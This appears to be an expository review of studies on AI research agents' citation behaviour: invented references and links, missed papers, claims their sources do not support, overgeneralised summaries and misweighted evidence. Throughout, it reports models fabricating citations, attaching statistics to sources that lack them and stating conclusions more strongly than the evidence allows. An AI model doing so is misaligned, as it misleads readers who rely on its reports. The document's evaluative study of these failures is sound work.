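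Naser's rates are probably too high. Naser counts a reference as invented if its best match in three databases scored below 80 out of 100, and 58.3% of the supposed inventions scored between 65 and 79. In a sample of 75 references from that band, 71 were real. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the range across models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. Many of the supposed inventions were garbled references to real papers, so the ranking of fields may partly reflect how often models garble titles in each field.

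Comparing the references that several models produce is an easy way to check them. Invented references vary from model to model because the training text doesn't determine them. Naser found that titles produced by only one model matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles produced by three or more. The check works best for well-known papers, since several models are unlikely to produce the title of the same obscure paper.

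Older studies found the same dependence on familiarity. In 2024, Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o without retrieval invented 78.7% of the papers it cited in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues varied the topic within a single field. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28–29% on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied less. GPT-4o is now obsolete, so we can infer little about current models from these percentages. The Linardon result is still useful because it shows that a shift can occur within one discipline, where the journals and research methods stay much the same.

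### Invented links from agents that search

Web search doesn't fully prevent a system from inventing links, because the system can still write one from memory. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens in models from 2024 and 2025. They opened each cited link and, if it was dead, looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link with an archived copy as stale and one without a copy as invented. The archive is incomplete, so some links to pages that once existed count as invented.

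Rao and colleagues tested AI systems on 100 research questions, mostly about finance, science and technology, and found that the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent. Deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links overall, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But the study included only two deep research agents, and almost three-quarters of the deep research links came from Gemini's. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, less than most of the models with ordinary search. The difference may therefore have more to do with how Gemini's agent handled links than with deep research in general.

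Rao and colleagues compared fields using 168,021 links that three models gave in answer to experts' questions from 32 fields. The share of dead links, whether stale or invented, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share varied more, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. A field whose websites disappear quickly will have a high share of dead links even if the models invent none, so these figures can't show where models invent the most links.

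Dead links are easy to catch. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged. The tool doesn't check whether a live page supports the claim.

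### From invented papers to missing ones

A stricter design lets the agent cite only what it has retrieved. OpenScholar (2024) was an early example. In the comparison where GPT-4o invented most of its references, OpenScholar's own 8-billion-parameter model invented none in either field. Retrieval also improved answers. On 100 computer science questions, GPT-4o's correctness score rose from 45.0 to 57.7 when it ran inside OpenScholar.

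The risk then is that the index lacks a relevant paper. That paper can't appear in the answer, and the reader sees no sign that it is missing. Expert reviewers noted that OpenScholar didn't always find the most representative papers. Asai and colleagues tested it in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience, and warned that the results may not apply to fields with more restricted access to papers.

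*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of seven deep research agents. Romanov and colleagues asked each agent, in five separate runs, to find up to 20 experimental papers from before 2005 that measured how strongly cardiac troponin C binds calcium. This protein sets off contraction in heart muscle when calcium binds to it. A 2006 review that Niederer co-wrote had collected such measurements from 19 experimental papers, many of them from the 1980s.

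| Agent | Average share of the 19 papers found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.9% |
| Edison, a specialised literature agent | 29.5% |

The leading agent missed about half of the papers, and its results ranged from 37% found in its worst run to 74% in its best. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of the 60 different papers it cited, and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. The other five agents invented none, so their problem had shifted from inventing papers to missing them.

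Romanov and colleagues also gave models the papers directly, which helps to separate failures in finding papers from failures in reading them. With 18 of the papers and an expert's instructions, GPT-5.5 reported 95.7% of the measurements and experimental conditions correctly. When it had to find the papers itself, it recovered 37.1%, even with its five runs pooled. The instructions also differed, but they probably explain little of the drop, because GPT-5.5 still scored 90.3% on eight of the papers with instructions it had written itself.

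It is harder to say why the agents missed so much, but Romanov and colleagues suggest that limited access to papers may have contributed. Of the real papers the agents cited, 63% were free to read, and for Edison the figure was 91%. These figures cover only papers the agents found, so they don't measure how many of the missed papers were behind paywalls.

The age of some papers may also have hurt performance. Two were available only as scanned images, and the software that converted them to text corrupted the exponents in their numbers. Papers from the 1980s also used older terms, which caused errors in models that followed their instructions literally. On one paper from 1987, Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. Romanov and colleagues observed these problems while the models were reading, but they could affect searching too. A search engine can't match words that a bad scan has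 garbled, and a query in modern terms may not match a paper that uses the old ones. If so, models would have trouble finding old papers by search, in addition to their trouble recalling recent ones from memory.

The test covers one narrow question and uses one review's choice of papers as its standard, so an agent may have found good papers that the review left out. Still, the troponin result isn't unusually bad. Romanov and colleagues cite an earlier review of AI tools for evidence synthesis, by Clark and colleagues (2025), in which searches missed 68–96% of the relevant studies.

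### Comparing answers across 75 fields

Comparing how well agents do in different fields takes a broad set of questions, such as *RESEARCHQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4.1 mini wrote its 21,400 questions from sections of survey articles in leading journals and conferences across 75 fields. Each question has a checklist of about eight points that a good answer should cover, such as a particular finding, comparison or paper. A separate run of GPT-4.1 mini grades how well an answer covers each point, from 0 to 4, and coverage is the average grade as a percentage of the maximum.

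Yifei and colleagues tested 18 systems on about 3,700 of the questions, 50 from each field. The best, Perplexity's deep research agent, reached 75.3%. The differences between groups of fields were small:

- On average, the systems covered 4.8 points more in the physical sciences than in the humanities, and 3.2 points more than in the health sciences.
- The humanities were among the two lowest groups for all 18 systems.
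- Perplexity's agent scored 76.8% in the physical sciences and 72.5% in the humanities.

The consistency across systems suggests a real difference, but it could come from the questions or the grader as easily as from the agents. The experts who checked the questions and grades came from only eight fields, and most worked on language processing or computer vision. The test may also understate the problem of access. Yifei and colleagues could use only the 134,000 of 615,000 candidate surveys whose full text they could download, so topics with mostly closed surveys are likely to be under-represented.

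Retrieval did not guarantee better coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 68.8% from memory and 59.9% when it wrote from 20 retrieved passages, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also did slightly worse with passages than without. These questions come from surveys in leading venues, so they may favour topics the models had already learned well. Even the best system fully satisfied fewer than 11% of the checklist points that asked for a particular citation.

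### A structured store for one field

A team can prepare one field's literature in advance instead of searching more widely. *From Papers to Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) does this for flexible sensors made from conductive fibres. Its store, MS3, holds evidence from 13,689 papers. OpenScholar gives the model blocks of text and leaves it to work out how findings fit together. MS3 instead records each finding as a chain of four steps: the material, the sensor, the signal it produces and the system that uses the signal. Every link in the chain points to an excerpt, and the software keeps an excerpt only if it matches the source text exactly. If a paper doesn't describe one of the steps, the store leaves that step blank.

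Chen and colleagues tested ten models on two sets of questions. The main set has 300 questions about papers in the store. Of the 200 questions in the other set, 100 are on topics the store covers, 50 on nearby topics and 50 on distant ones. Another language model graded the answers without being told which method had produced them.

| Evidence given to the model | Correctness, covered questions | Correctness, mixed questions |
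|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | not tested |
| Web search | 55.6% | 53.6% |
| Full text of the right paper | 76.7% | not tested |
| MS3 | 82.5% | 55.6% |
| MS3 and web search | not tested | 60.1% |

On covered questions, MS3 beat web search by 26.9 points. It also beat the full text of the right paper, presumably because the model didn't have to pick the relevant parts out of a long document. On the mixed questions, its lead over web search shrank to 2.0 points. Chen and colleagues give one score for the whole mixed set, so the gains on covered, nearby and distant topics can't be compared directly. If MS3 had kept its 26.9-point lead on the covered half, it would have had to trail web search by about 23 points on the other half to finish 2 points ahead.

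MS3 probably didn't keep its full lead over the web search. Several questions in the main set name a paper, and MS3 can look up a title directly. Chen and colleagues removed all titles from the mixed set, so MS3 had to search by matching words. This kind of search can fail when the terms are unfamiliar. For example, a question about "stretchable yarn electrodes" may miss a paper on "elastic conductive fibres". The smaller lead therefore reflects both missing coverage and a harder search. The web search was also limited to three queries and four sources per question, and a full research agent might have done better.

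Combining MS3 with web search gave the best average on the mixed set, and nine of the ten models did better with both than with either alone. The tenth, Kimi K3, scored 41.7% with both and 49.2% with web search alone. Chen and colleagues also propose a fuller procedure, in which the agent checks whether the stored evidence is sufficient, goes back to the original papers if it isn't, and searches the web if the store has no relevant paper. They haven't tested this procedure as a whole or built a store for a second field. A second field would need its own scheme in place of material, sensor, signal and system, and probably newly trained models to extract the evidence.

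## When a cited source supports a claim

An agent can cite a real, relevant paper for something the paper doesn't show. A source supports a claim when it gives adequate reason to accept the claim as worded. The source must exist, concern the topic, state the finding, and justify the claim's scope and strength.

### Four conditions and a mouse study

Suppose that in 2021 a researcher called Lee gave drug X or a placebo to 24 mice with colitis, an inflammation of the colon. After two weeks, the colons of the treated mice contained 30% less TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation. An agent cites this study for the claim "drug X reduces inflammation".

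| Condition | Wording that passes | Wording that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Lee's 2021 study tested drug X in mice" | "Lee's 2023 study tested drug X in mice" (Lee published no such study) |
| Topic | "Researchers have tried drug X against colitis" | "Drug X is cheap to manufacture" |
| Finding | "Drug X lowered TNF in mice with colitis" | "Drug X healed ulcers in mice with colitis" |
| Warrant | "In one small study, two weeks of drug X lowered a marker of inflammation in mice with colitis" | "Drug X reduces inflammation" |

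The overstatement in the last wording is hard to catch because Lee might have used the same words. Papers sometimes state their results more broadly than their experiments allow, so a claim can match an abstract word for word and still be too broad. *RIGOURATE* (2026) checks the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction against the evidence in the same paper. It calls a claim partially overstated when the evidence supports some parts of the claim but other parts go beyond it. "Drug X reduces inflammation" fits that description, since Lee measured one marker in one disease in mice.

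A program can check whether a paper exists, and a careful reader can check what it reports. Judging how well its findings support a claim takes knowledge of the field. A colitis specialist knows how often a fall in TNF in mice has led to a treatment that works in people. Similarly, 24 animals may be plenty in one field and too few in another. An agent that moves to a new field may therefore still cite real papers and report their findings accurately, but misjudge how much those findings justify.

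A claim can have full support from its source and still be false, for example if Lee's measurements were wrong. A report can also be fairly accurate and cite almost nothing. *DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source research agents. Smolagents Open Deep Research had the highest factuality score of the three but rarely attached sources to its claims.

### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured existence, topic and finding separately. In this May 2026 study, 14 models searched the web and wrote cited reports. A program matched each sentence to its citations and fetched the cited pages. Each pair then passed or failed three tests:

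- Link Works: the page opens.
- Relevant Content: a language model judges that the page covers the same topic as the sentence.
- Fact Check: a language model judges that the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. If they are absent from the page, the citation fails.

The 11 commercial models did well on the first two tests, with at least 94% of links working and at least 80% of pages on topic, but their Fact Check scores ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 scored 100% for links and 93.7% for relevance, but only 47.7% for facts. Onweller and colleagues drew on 130 questions, but each model may have answered only 30, because the share of questions on which each produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth.

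They also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, Fact Check | Claude Opus 4.6, Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The fall from 2 calls to 150 averaged 42 percentage points, while links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with more sources mixes up what each one reported.

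The method may cause part of the fall. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Longer reports probably contain more sentences that the citation wasn't meant to cover. These sentences would be on topic but fail the Fact Check, which matches the pattern in the table. The scores at two calls are also the least certain, because a report based on two searches can't have many citations. Still, even the better model's citations failed about two times in five after a deep search, and a reader who only checked that the links opened would not have noticed the failures.

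### Citation accuracy and thoroughness

A report can cite a source that doesn't support a statement, or fail to cite one that does. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures both errors using two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources a language model judges to support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a supporting source. Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting statement–source pairs that the report cites. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and there are ten supporting pairs, so accuracy is 4/7 (57%) and thoroughness is 4/10 (40%).

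The results below are from August 2025. A statement counts as unsupported if it is relevant to the question and none of the listed sources supports it.

| Deep research agent | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
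| Gemini | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

(The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%.) Perplexity's row looks odd because 58% of its citations are accurate while 97.5% of its relevant statements have no support. If both figures are right, most of the accurate citations must belong to statements that the grading model considered irrelevant. The grading is also only moderately reliable, since the language model's judgements of support had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones on 100 statement–source pairs.

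GPT-5.4's lower score in the Fact Check (47.7%, against GPT-5's 79.1% here) isn't evidence that OpenAI's models got worse, because the two studies used different questions and different rules for matching citations to sentences. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also left out the roughly 15% of pages they couldn't read. More than half of their 303 questions were slanted debate prompts, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, which are unlike most research questions.

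### Scores by field

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, compares results across fields. It has 100 tasks in ten domains, based on requests from Perplexity's users. Experts wrote a checklist of about 39 points for each task, and a language model grades each report against it.

| Domain | Perplexity (Claude Opus 4.6) | Claude Opus 4.6 with search | Gemini Deep Research | OpenAI Deep Research (o3) |
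|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 90.2% | 88.6% | 83.5% | 66.7% |
| Academic | 82.8% | 72.0% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| Medicine | 80.5% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Finance | 71.0% | 48.5% | 49.4% | 42.1% |
| Technology | 63.1% | 53.2% | 56.8% | 46.3% |

The same system can score 40 points lower in finance than in law, but this gap doesn't measure how often citations fail in each field. Only about 12% of the checklist points concern citations, and they reward a report for citing the right primary documents. Each domain has ten tasks on average, so a few hard ones can change its score substantially. Perplexity also sent a task back for revision whenever its own agent scored above 90% on it, which may have hidden some of the differences between fields.

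The scores by type of criterion are more informative about whether the cited sources support the claims. Perplexity's agent scored 90.3% for presentation but 67.9% for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citation quality.

Scores depend heavily on the grading model. The best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. Newer models score higher. In June 2026, Steel.dev's leaderboard *DRACO* (2026) listed Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4%, but that result comes from Anthropic's own test with another judge, so it isn't comparable with the original scores. On the same leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% with one judge and 58.8% with another.

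### Summaries that are broader than the study

A model can lose a claim's warrant simply by dropping a qualifier. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- A statement about particular people becomes a generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". "Parental warmth is protective" is a generic.
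- A result moves from the past tense to the present, so that "coffee did not cause" becomes "coffee does not cause".
- A description becomes advice, as when results that favour a diet turn into a recommendation to adopt it.

One trial found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment for these patients and omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the duration.

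Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in a summary as in the original abstract. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. This comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the odds ratio was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the expert summaries were broad, that ratio would mean about 55% of the model summaries were, which is less than three times as many, not nearly five.

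Models differed widely in how often their summaries drew broad conclusions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. From the same 100, LLaMA 3.3 70B produced 89 broad summaries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 31. No Claude model's rate differed significantly from that of the original abstracts. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

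The effect also depended on the field. Besides the medical abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 abstracts from general science journals. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries raised the number of broad conclusions from 20 to 50 in medicine but only from 88 to 91 in general science, where there was little room to rise. Top medical journals commonly report results in the past tense, so a model that summarises them in the usual style of other sciences will overgeneralise by this measure. The measure only compares a summary with the original text, so it can't show whether the evidence supported either one.

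### Newer models

All ten models are now old. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer ones in October 2026 with a method that comes closer to testing whether the evidence warrants a claim. They extract a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence.

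In one report, an agent concluded that generating images token by token, as language models generate text, looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion. A paper the agent cited did report that human raters preferred the token-based model. But in a table in the same paper, that model scored lower on an automated test.

On the largest of the four question sets, the share of materially overstated conclusions was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The GPT models stayed closest to their sources here, whereas Claude had done so in the earlier study. The two studies' tasks differ too much to tell whether the GPT models have overtaken Claude or whether summarising one paper and drawing conclusions from many are separate skills.

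Systems that cite more documents tended to overstate more, but Singha Roy and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of documents and the score within a single system. They suggest that shallow reading, rather than the number of sources, explains the overstatement. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

Models can also understate what the evidence supports. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, compared with 12% and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the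 models weakened or narrowed 3–11% of the claims, compared with 14–33% under most of the prompts that mentioned review, and the rewrites had about as few unsupported qualifications as the originals. A needlessly hedged claim would usually pass a test of support, since the evidence for a strong claim also supports a weaker one. But readers learn less from it, and may skim past the qualifiers that matter.

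### Readers who can't restore the qualifier

Suppose an agent cites a mouse study for the claim that "drug X reduces inflammation" and leaves out "in mice". A colitis researcher will read this as a claim about mice and knows how far such studies usually carry over, so the omission matters little. A chemist looking for new uses of drug X has only the sentence to go on and may read it as a claim about patients. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics, which are unquantified statements like this one. They warn that generics invite overgeneralisation, especially when audiences read them differently.

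Fields also differ in how strongly researchers word their findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims, which came out weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences, such as mathematics. A mathematician may be used to unhedged statements that hold without exception, and could easily read an unhedged summary of a psychology experiment the same way.

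One remedy is to write down the limits of what a field's evidence can support. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system for automating medical reviews, scans its drafts for 12 patterns of overclaiming. It flags causal verbs in reports of observational studies, recommendations for patients outside the group studied, and definitive statements about a treatment when more than half of the variation between trials reflects real differences rather than chance. Such a list helps readers who know little about medicine, but it has to be adapted for other fields. A version for condensed-matter physics would need, for example, a rule that flags any claim of superconductivity based on electrical resistance alone.

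### Where unsupported statements enter

Many research agents pass findings through several summaries before the final report, and each summary is another chance to lose a qualifier or a citation. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced the mistakes in three open-source systems in August 2026. In all three, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. They compared each component's output with its own input and distinguished four mistakes:

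- a hallucination, where the input doesn't fully support the sentence;
- reliance on input that had no citation;
- a sentence that leaves out its citation altogether;
- a sentence that carries only some of the citations it needs.

Components that condensed one document at a time made few mistakes. MS-Agent's searcher summarises each page separately, and 0.9% of the sampled sentences in its summaries were wrong. The searcher in Nvidia's AI-Q summarises all the pages from a query together, and 62.0% of its sentences were wrong. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%.

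Yet Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the researcher. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, where the orchestrator's input contained the evidence but the citations didn't lead readers to it. The third system, TrajectoryKit, runs a small model at every step, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

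The 84.7% figure probably overstates the orchestrator's share, because the tracing works backwards from the final report and stops at the first component that made a mistake. If the researcher invents a finding and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. Each change raised it from about 65% to 70%, but the standard errors are three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller. The share of citations that were accurate also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the excerpts and to 91.0% with the instruction. Neither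 change lowered the quality of the reports.

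## How sources are given the wrong weight

An agent can find the right papers, report each one accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion because it relied most on the weakest of them. Source weight is how much a source influences the agent's conclusion. A statistician who combines studies chooses the source weights and writes them down, but an agent's source weights are implicit in the text the base model produces. An outsider can only infer them, for instance by adding or removing a source and seeing whether the answer changes.

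There are several ways to get the weights wrong, even when every qualifier survives. An agent may count the papers on each side, ignore how the studies were designed, or take a high citation count or a confident tone as a sign of reliability. It may use a paper that the journal has retracted or that later work has overturned. It may also count one dataset twice because two papers report it. (Weight of evidence is a different quantity, which measures how far a finding should shift the odds of a hypothesis.)

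### Four small studies and one large trial

Suppose five studies test whether a drug relieves chronic pain. Four are small, have no control group, and only measure patients' pain before and after treatment. Each finds an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations in the pain score, with a standard error of 0.25, which is roughly how far chance alone moves such an estimate. The fifth is a large randomised trial that compares the drug with a placebo and finds an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05.

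Each small study's estimate is two standard errors from zero, enough to pass the usual test of significance, while the trial's is only one. An agent that counts significant results gets four to one in the drug's favour. The usual alternative is inverse-variance pooling, which weights each study by one over its squared standard error. Each small study then gets a weight of 16 and the trial gets 400, so the pooled effect is

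$$\frac{4 \times 16 \times 0.5 + 400 \times 0.05}{4 \times 16 + 400} = \frac{52}{464} \approx 0.11.$$

| Method | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the five studies | 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.61 |
| Random-effects pooling | 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Inverse-variance pooling | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Trial alone | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

The trial has 86% of the weight in inverse-variance pooling, yet the pooled estimate is still more than twice the trial's, and its confidence interval excludes zero. The weights account for random error but not for bias. People tend to seek treatment when their pain is at its worst, so many would have improved anyway, and in a study without a control group that improvement is counted as an effect of the drug. All four small studies share this bias, and adding more like them would increase the bias in the pooled estimate, which would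 reach 0.33 with 40 such studies. Excluding them leaves the trial's estimate of 0.05, which suggests that the drug does little or nothing.

Random-effects pooling assumes that the true effect varies between studies, and it gives the studies more equal weights when their results disagree. Here it cuts the trial's share of the weight from 86% to 33%. An agent could therefore run a standard meta-analysis, make no arithmetic errors, and conclude that the drug works well.

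Exclusion isn't always right either. If nobody had run a trial, the four small studies would be the only evidence. In a disease that never improves by itself, a comparison of patients before and after treatment can be convincing. An agent needs to know about the disease to choose between these methods, because the five estimates and their standard errors look the same whether or not the disease improves by itself.

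If the four small papers all described the same patients, they would count as one study, and inverse-variance pooling would give 0.07. Such overlap is common. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines, which found five trials reported in 12 records. An agent that treated each record as a separate trial would count 12 trials instead of five.

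### Matching the conclusions of medical reviews

MedEvidence, a benchmark by Polzak and colleagues, gives models the studies that Cochrane reviewers used and checks whether the models reach the reviewers' conclusions. Because the models receive the studies, a wrong answer can't come from a failed search. In May 2025, 24 models answered 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model can also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

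The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Models did better when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. The models seldom answered "uncertain effect", which means the effect is unknown, and often confused it with "no difference", which means the treatments perform about equally.

All 24 models wrongly answered a question about whether daily testing of contacts of COVID-19 cases in schools led to more infections than ten days of isolation. The only study found no significant difference, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but mentioned neither problem. On another question, two studies of drainage after surgery had conflicting results. The reviewers pooled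 them and found no overall difference, while DeepSeek V3 described the conflict and answered "uncertain effect".

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack scepticism. But the measure is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself decided whether a source agreed, by answering the question from that source alone. The result at least shows that the model has trouble when the right answer requires pooling studies or doubting them. No model reached 60% even on questions with a single source, so conflict between studies is not the only difficulty.

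The models' accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence when a second prompt told them how to appraise it. The prompt asked them to act as Cochrane reviewers, describe each study's design and population, and grade it on a scale from expert opinion up to meta-analyses of randomised trials. Five of the weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%. Extra training on medical text didn't help either, and usually made models worse.

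Average accuracy was 27.6% in psychology and neurology, 34.1% in surgery, and 63.3% in oncology and haematology. A specialty in which reviewers often answered "uncertain effect" would have low scores for that reason alone, so these figures may not mean that models know less about surgery. The models also had only the abstracts for 215 of the 329 articles, which often omit the flaws that make a reviewer doubt a study.

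Jung and colleagues test the whole task, including the search. Their benchmark, SciConBench, has about 9,210 questions from Cochrane reviews. For each question, the agent must search the web and write a one-paragraph conclusion from what it finds. They used 268 questions from reviews published after the tested models' training data ended. They measure recall against the atomic facts in the reviewers' conclusion. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. An answer with ten facts, six supported and one contradicted, has a precision of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

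When Jung and colleagues blocked access to the reviews, the best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, reached a factual F1 of 0.337. A newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, reached 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95. The systems' scores are low partly because a true fact lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it. Contradicting the review is harder to excuse, and 44.8% to 84.0% of conclusions did so in at least one fact, depending on the system and setting.

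More sources didn't reliably lead to better conclusions. With the reviews blocked, GPT-5.1 scored 0.300 with search and 0.332 from memory, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.194 with search and 0.239 from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score barely changed. Jung and colleagues closely read 20 agent logs and found errors in combining the evidence in 18, but errors in finding or selecting it in only six. Some agents presented very uncertain evidence as firm, and some reported effect sizes that weren't in any source they had retrieved.

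The same study audited three tools that the public and doctors already use, this time without blocking anything.

| Tool | Factual F1 | Conclusions with at least one contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians | 0.522 | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 59.0% |

When asked about a treatment, these tools gave answers that contradicted the Cochrane review in some respect more often than not. Jung and colleagues blame poor synthesis rather than missing information, because the reviews were available on the web. But a tool may not have opened the relevant review, so some of these errors may come from the search.

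### A preference for famous papers

Some scaffolds give popular papers extra weight by design. OpenScholar, for example, adds citation counts to its relevance scores. Models also favour such papers without being told to. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to write replacements. Each model saw the sentences before and after the gap and had to supply the same number of real references as the original.

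The models' references had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those human authors chose for the same kind of sentence. The ratio was 3.6 for GPT-5.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The models' references were also older.

The work that human authors disagreed with or contrasted with their own tended to be newer and less cited, averaging 322 citations against 670 for references that only gave background. The models wrote fewer contrasting sentences than the authors (10.7–17.2%, against 19.3%) and turned 12.5–31.1% of the authors' contrasting sentences into supporting ones. A critique of a well-known result is usually newer and less cited than the result itself, so an agent with these habits would be more likely to cite the original finding than the paper that undermined it.

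The study measures which papers the models recall rather than how they weigh papers they have just read. Liu and colleagues also dropped references they couldn't match to a database, which ranged from 18% of DeepSeek-V3.2's references to 60% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Since models recall famous papers best, the remaining references were bound to skew towards them. An agent that retrieves its sources might show a weaker preference for famous papers, unless its search tool ranks results by citations.

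Citation counts are a particularly poor guide when an agent changes field. Fifty citations may be a lot in a small branch of mathematics and ordinary in cancer research, so a threshold that works in one field can exclude most of the good work in another.

### Retracted papers and false documents

Papers can keep their citations after a journal retracts them, and a base model's training data may include a paper many times but its retraction notice only once or never. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention online. The models had no web access, and journals had retracted all the articles at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek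 R1 88%.

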